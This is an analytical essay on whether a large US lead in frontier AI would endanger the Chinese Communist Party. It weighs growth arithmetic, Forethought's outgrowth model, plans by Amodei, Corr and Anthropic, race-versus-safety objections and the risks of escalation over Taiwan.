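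On present evidence, rapid AI adoption is a greater political danger to the party than trailing in frontier AI, which would do it little harm. The danger from adoption is still a forecast, however. Beijing can reduce it by slowing deployment, which it has started to do, or by paying people who lose their jobs. If American chip limits slowed the automation of Chinese offices, they would also reduce the danger, and the party could blame Washington for the lost growth.

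## Whether a very large AI lead would change the answer

A lag in frontier AI does China little harm if it lasts only months and AI adds no more than a point or two a year to growth. Some people who build AI expect it to add far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If AI also speeds up research in medicine, energy and weapons, a lag of one or two years could leave China far behind in wealth, health and military power.

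The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew faster than others. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. But that gap took two centuries to widen, and Mali has never had much industry, whereas China is the world's largest manufacturer.

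### The arithmetic of a large gap

Suppose AI raises output at the frontier by 20% a year, compounding continuously, and China follows the same path 18 months later. China's output is then e^(−0.2 × 1.5), or 74%, of what it would be at the frontier, a shortfall of about 26%. If growth compounds once a year, the shortfall is 24%. The table gives the shortfall for other growth rates and lags.

| AI's yearly contribution to growth | Nine-month lag | 18-month lag | 24-month lag |
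|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| 50% | 31% | 53% | 63% |

A loss of 26% is more than 20 times the loss from a nine-month lag when AI adds 1.5% a year. But it would lower the level of China's output without slowing its growth, so AI would still be adding 20% a year. Output would double in about three and a half years, faster than in any sustained boom the party has overseen. Families who compared their lives with a few years earlier would have little to complain about, unless most of the gains went to other people.

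Chinese citizens might complain if they compared themselves with Americans, but China has long been much poorer than the United States. In 2022, output per person was about $19,000 in China and $52,000 in the United States, according to figures charted by the research organisation Forethought. China's was 37% of the American level, and a further 26% fall relative to the United States would lower it to 27%.

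A constant lag does more harm if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose AI adds 5% to output at the frontier in the first year, then 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three, and China is always one year behind. China's output is then 5% below the frontier's after one year and 29% below it after four. A lag could matter most under this version of the claim.

A lot would have to go right for AI to produce such growth. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by the American funder Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). The report judged growth above 30% a year plausible by 2100 but far from certain. The objections it considers include diminishing returns to research and the possibility that a few tasks AI can't do could hold back everything else. For example, an AI system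 may design a drug in a day, but doctors still need years to test it on patients. If AI did 60% of the work in an economy instantly and the other 40% took as long as before, output could rise to at most two and a half times its previous level.

The lag would also have to be much longer than it is now. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and eighteen months is twice that. Chinese firms would also have to be unable to benefit from better American models in some other way, such as by copying the products those models helped to design.

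### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how an economic lead might keep widening. Today a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers, but if AI and robots could do all human work, it could do so by building more chips and robots. Those would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them, so growth would keep speeding up.

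In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two economies of sizes 100 and 80 don't trade, and the larger one starts out growing at 10% a year, the smaller one starts out growing at 8%. After five years, their sizes are 200 and 133. After nine years, they are 1,000 and 286, and the smaller economy's share of the total has fallen from 44% to 22%.

In this model, larger economies grow faster, and China's economy is large. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70% if it did for the United States what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

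Forethought is fairly convinced by one objection, that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan once grew much faster than the United States because they adopted technologies that others had already developed. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in German factories, and the robots end up in Germany. Chinese factories would be at least as attractive to these companies, because China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

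Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The analysis doesn't cover military action or what would happen to the Chinese Communist Party.

One reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because spies will have no human researchers to recruit. A head start of years, or perhaps only months, might then be enough. The lack of human researchers would protect a discovery while it stayed inside a data centre. But a discovery earns little until somebody sells products based on it, and rivals can buy a robot or a drug and take it apart. The leader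 would have to choose between keeping its technology secret and making the most money from it.

### Proposals that depend on a large lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by delaying rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain, in which they "give up competing with democracies" and receive all the benefits.

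Amodei doesn't name China in the passage or say that an autocracy must give up power at home to get the benefits. He treats democracy within each country as a separate problem, which he hopes democracies could address by supplying information and AI services that autocrats can't block. These could include an AI adviser for dissidents modelled on Srđa Popović, who helped topple Serbia's Slobodan Milošević. Amodei also expects better health and education to encourage democracy, because people generally want more self-expression once their other needs are met.

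Amodei expects people to demand freedom as their lives improve, while the strategists expect the party to weaken as prosperity falls short of expectations. The historical evidence for Amodei's view is mixed. He notes that American policymakers once believed trade would make China freer as it grew richer, and that this "very much didn't happen". He also sees no strong reason to think AI inherently favours democracy, and he calls many of his political ideas vague.

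In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, political risk analyst Anders Corr (2025) turns the essay into a plan for China. The democracies would offer China AI's civilian benefits if Beijing stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr adds that the benefits might be large enough to persuade Beijing to grant reforms without such a movement, or to lift censorship itself.

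Corr admits that the plan may sound unlikely, and it requires the democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Corr doesn't address another flaw, which is that the party would have good reason to refuse the offer if it knew this was the first step in a campaign to end its rule. The democracies could reassure Beijing by promising to leave its censorship alone, but then they would lose the part of the plan that is supposed to bring democracy.

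Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is more specific about the lead and claims less about its effects. The company argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the lead is that large and growing, so China doesn't match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States doesn't act, and China stays a few months behind but makes up for it by adopting AI quickly and selling cheap systems abroad.

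Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. If American computing power doubles every year, that puts China about three and a half years behind in chips. Chinese companies have so far lagged much less in models than in chips, so 12 to 24 months is a reasonable guess at the lag in models that such controls could achieve. The newsletter *ChinAI #360* accuses Anthropic of dogma, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

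Anthropic lists four fronts of competition, including "resilience", which concerns which countries keep their politics stable while AI transforms their economies. Anthropic says its paper won't focus on resilience, and it does not predict that the party will fall. The company hopes a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Its main fear about Chinese politics is that frontier AI would strengthen the party by automating repression that now needs human enforcers. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. This fear does not imply that the party would collapse without frontier AI.

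### How a large gap might reach Chinese politics

People in China would notice the lack of a medicine sooner than a percentage point less growth. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If a new treatment could save 400,000 Chinese patients a year (an invented figure), an 18-month delay would lead to 600,000 preventable deaths, and many of the families would know that patients abroad were recovering.

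American companies already withhold AI itself. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere whose majority owners are based there. Medicines are harder to withhold because patents disclose how a drug is made, so Chinese companies could copy it without permission. The US government would also struggle to defend a ban on exporting cancer drugs to China.

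During the pandemic, Beijing chose to rely on less effective Chinese vaccines and never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for general use on the mainland. The protesters of November 2022 were angry about lockdowns much more than about vaccines. People might be angrier if a foreign government withheld drugs that cured diseases they had always feared, but the party could blame that government.

Beijing has already used this kind of reply. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Amodei called in September for a ban on selling powerful AI chips to China, the commerce ministry said his essay was proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Amodei runs a private company and was writing on his own website, so Beijing could get far more propaganda value from an official embargo on medicines.

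A long lag might also drive away talent. Anthropic expects the best researchers to keep moving to wherever the frontier is. Graylin estimates that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, so the country has many to lose. Beijing can pay them more or stop them from leaving, as it stopped the founders of Manus. If a few thousand engineers did move to California, the immediate political effect would be small because they couldn't protest in Beijing from there, but their departure would do more harm by lengthening the lag.

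Doubts among officials would be more dangerous, since splits at the top threaten autocrats more than public anger does. Specialists in China already notice the gap. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the arrival of its Mythos model to the other side mounting a Gatling gun while China was "still sharpening our swords". If American AI made Chinese weapons or codes obsolete, generals would see that the country was in trouble, whatever the public thought.

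Xi could restrict the most alarming comparisons to a small circle. Officials who saw them might not turn against the party, since someone frightened by American power could easily conclude that China needed more chips and tighter discipline.

Uncensored AI would threaten the party more directly, if people could get it. Amodei's proposal works only if the party can't block the service, and users would need a device and a connection that the police could look for. Open models are easier to obtain because people can run them without a connection. Graylin notes that small versions of Alibaba's Qwen run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. Dissidents may therefore get capable AI however far China lags. But its advice on organising a protest is much less useful when the police can identify the organisers.

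Faster progress would help the police too. An 18-month-old model is more powerful when progress is fast than when it is slow. If AI advanced quickly enough to make a lag very damaging, the party's systems in 2030 would trail America's but still be far better at reading messages and tracking people than anything it has today. Those systems would still be exposed to American hackers, but Washington would have to choose to attack them, and Beijing might treat that as an act of war.

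The party could also accept Amodei's bargain, making concessions abroad in return for the medicines and machines, and take credit for both. If the terms left its monopoly on power intact, the deal would probably make its rule more secure. Nationalists might object to the concessions, but patients and consumers would benefit from the imports.

### Whether the race is worth the risk

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Amodei's strategy would push China into racing too, and that both sides would then neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, both governments could lose power to the AI regardless of who finished first, unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better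 off than the loser.

This objection is serious even for someone who considers disaster unlikely. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 10% (invented figures). A strategist who chose to race would accept an additional 5-percentage-point risk of catastrophe for everyone, for a chance of weakening the party that depends on several other uncertain steps. Tegmark proposes that both countries adopt safety standards that allow controllable AI tools and keep anything uncontrollable off the market. He thinks each would do so out of self-interest. A party that tolerates no rivals has reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

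Supporters of a large lead reply that it makes safety easier. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, warns that the risks are greatest when democracies and their rivals are in a close race. Anthropic likewise argues that companies only months apart in AI development feel pressure to release models without enough testing.

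But a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it up. If American companies spent a year of an 18-month lead on safety while China kept going, six months would remain. At 20% growth a year, China's shortfall would drop from 26% to about 10%. The United States could keep its full lead only if China slowed down too. That may be why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now supports working with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He also repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

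Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience building businesses in China, doubts that anyone can win a decisive lead. He argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals soon reproduce any advantage in software. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Although Graylin does not make this point, the monopoly also did nothing obvious to weaken Stalin's hold on power in the Soviet Union.

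Graylin is more convincing about the present than the future. He puts the gap at two to three months, which is below most estimates for 2026. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile". It could widen as well as close. If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, the company with the best models and the most chips may pull away in a way that earlier software companies never could. Graylin's point about use would still apply. By his account, it can take more than a year to certify a model for the American military's classified work, so part of any lead would be gone before soldiers could use it.

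A large lead might also make China more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A common fear is that Xi, weakened at home, would invade Taiwan to distract the public, but Truex has "never found that argument remotely convincing" and sees nothing about the party's survival that would push Xi towards an invasion. Truex cites Liu and Li's online survey of more than 2,000 people in China, in which 55% found armed unification acceptable and 55% found the status quo acceptable. Just 31% accepted only aggressive options, and younger people were more likely to oppose force. An invasion would therefore be an unreliable way to regain popularity, and losing could end the party's rule. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands during an economic crisis in 1982, lost the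 war and were out of power by the end of the following year.

Truex's reply doesn't cover a government that attacks because it expects to be weaker later. If China's leaders believed that American AI would soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, they might think waiting was riskier than fighting. They could try to prevent that by sabotaging data centres, or by blockading or attacking Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Graylin expects that even a successful American first strike would bring swift and devastating retaliation, and American leaders would have to expect the same of a Chinese first strike.

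This danger grows with the size of the lead and is greatest if Beijing thinks the lead is meant to end the party's rule. A government that expects to survive in second place can wait and copy. American officials who want a large lead therefore have good reason to say publicly that they are not trying to bring down the party, and Beijing is more likely to believe them if influential Americans do not publish plans to do so.
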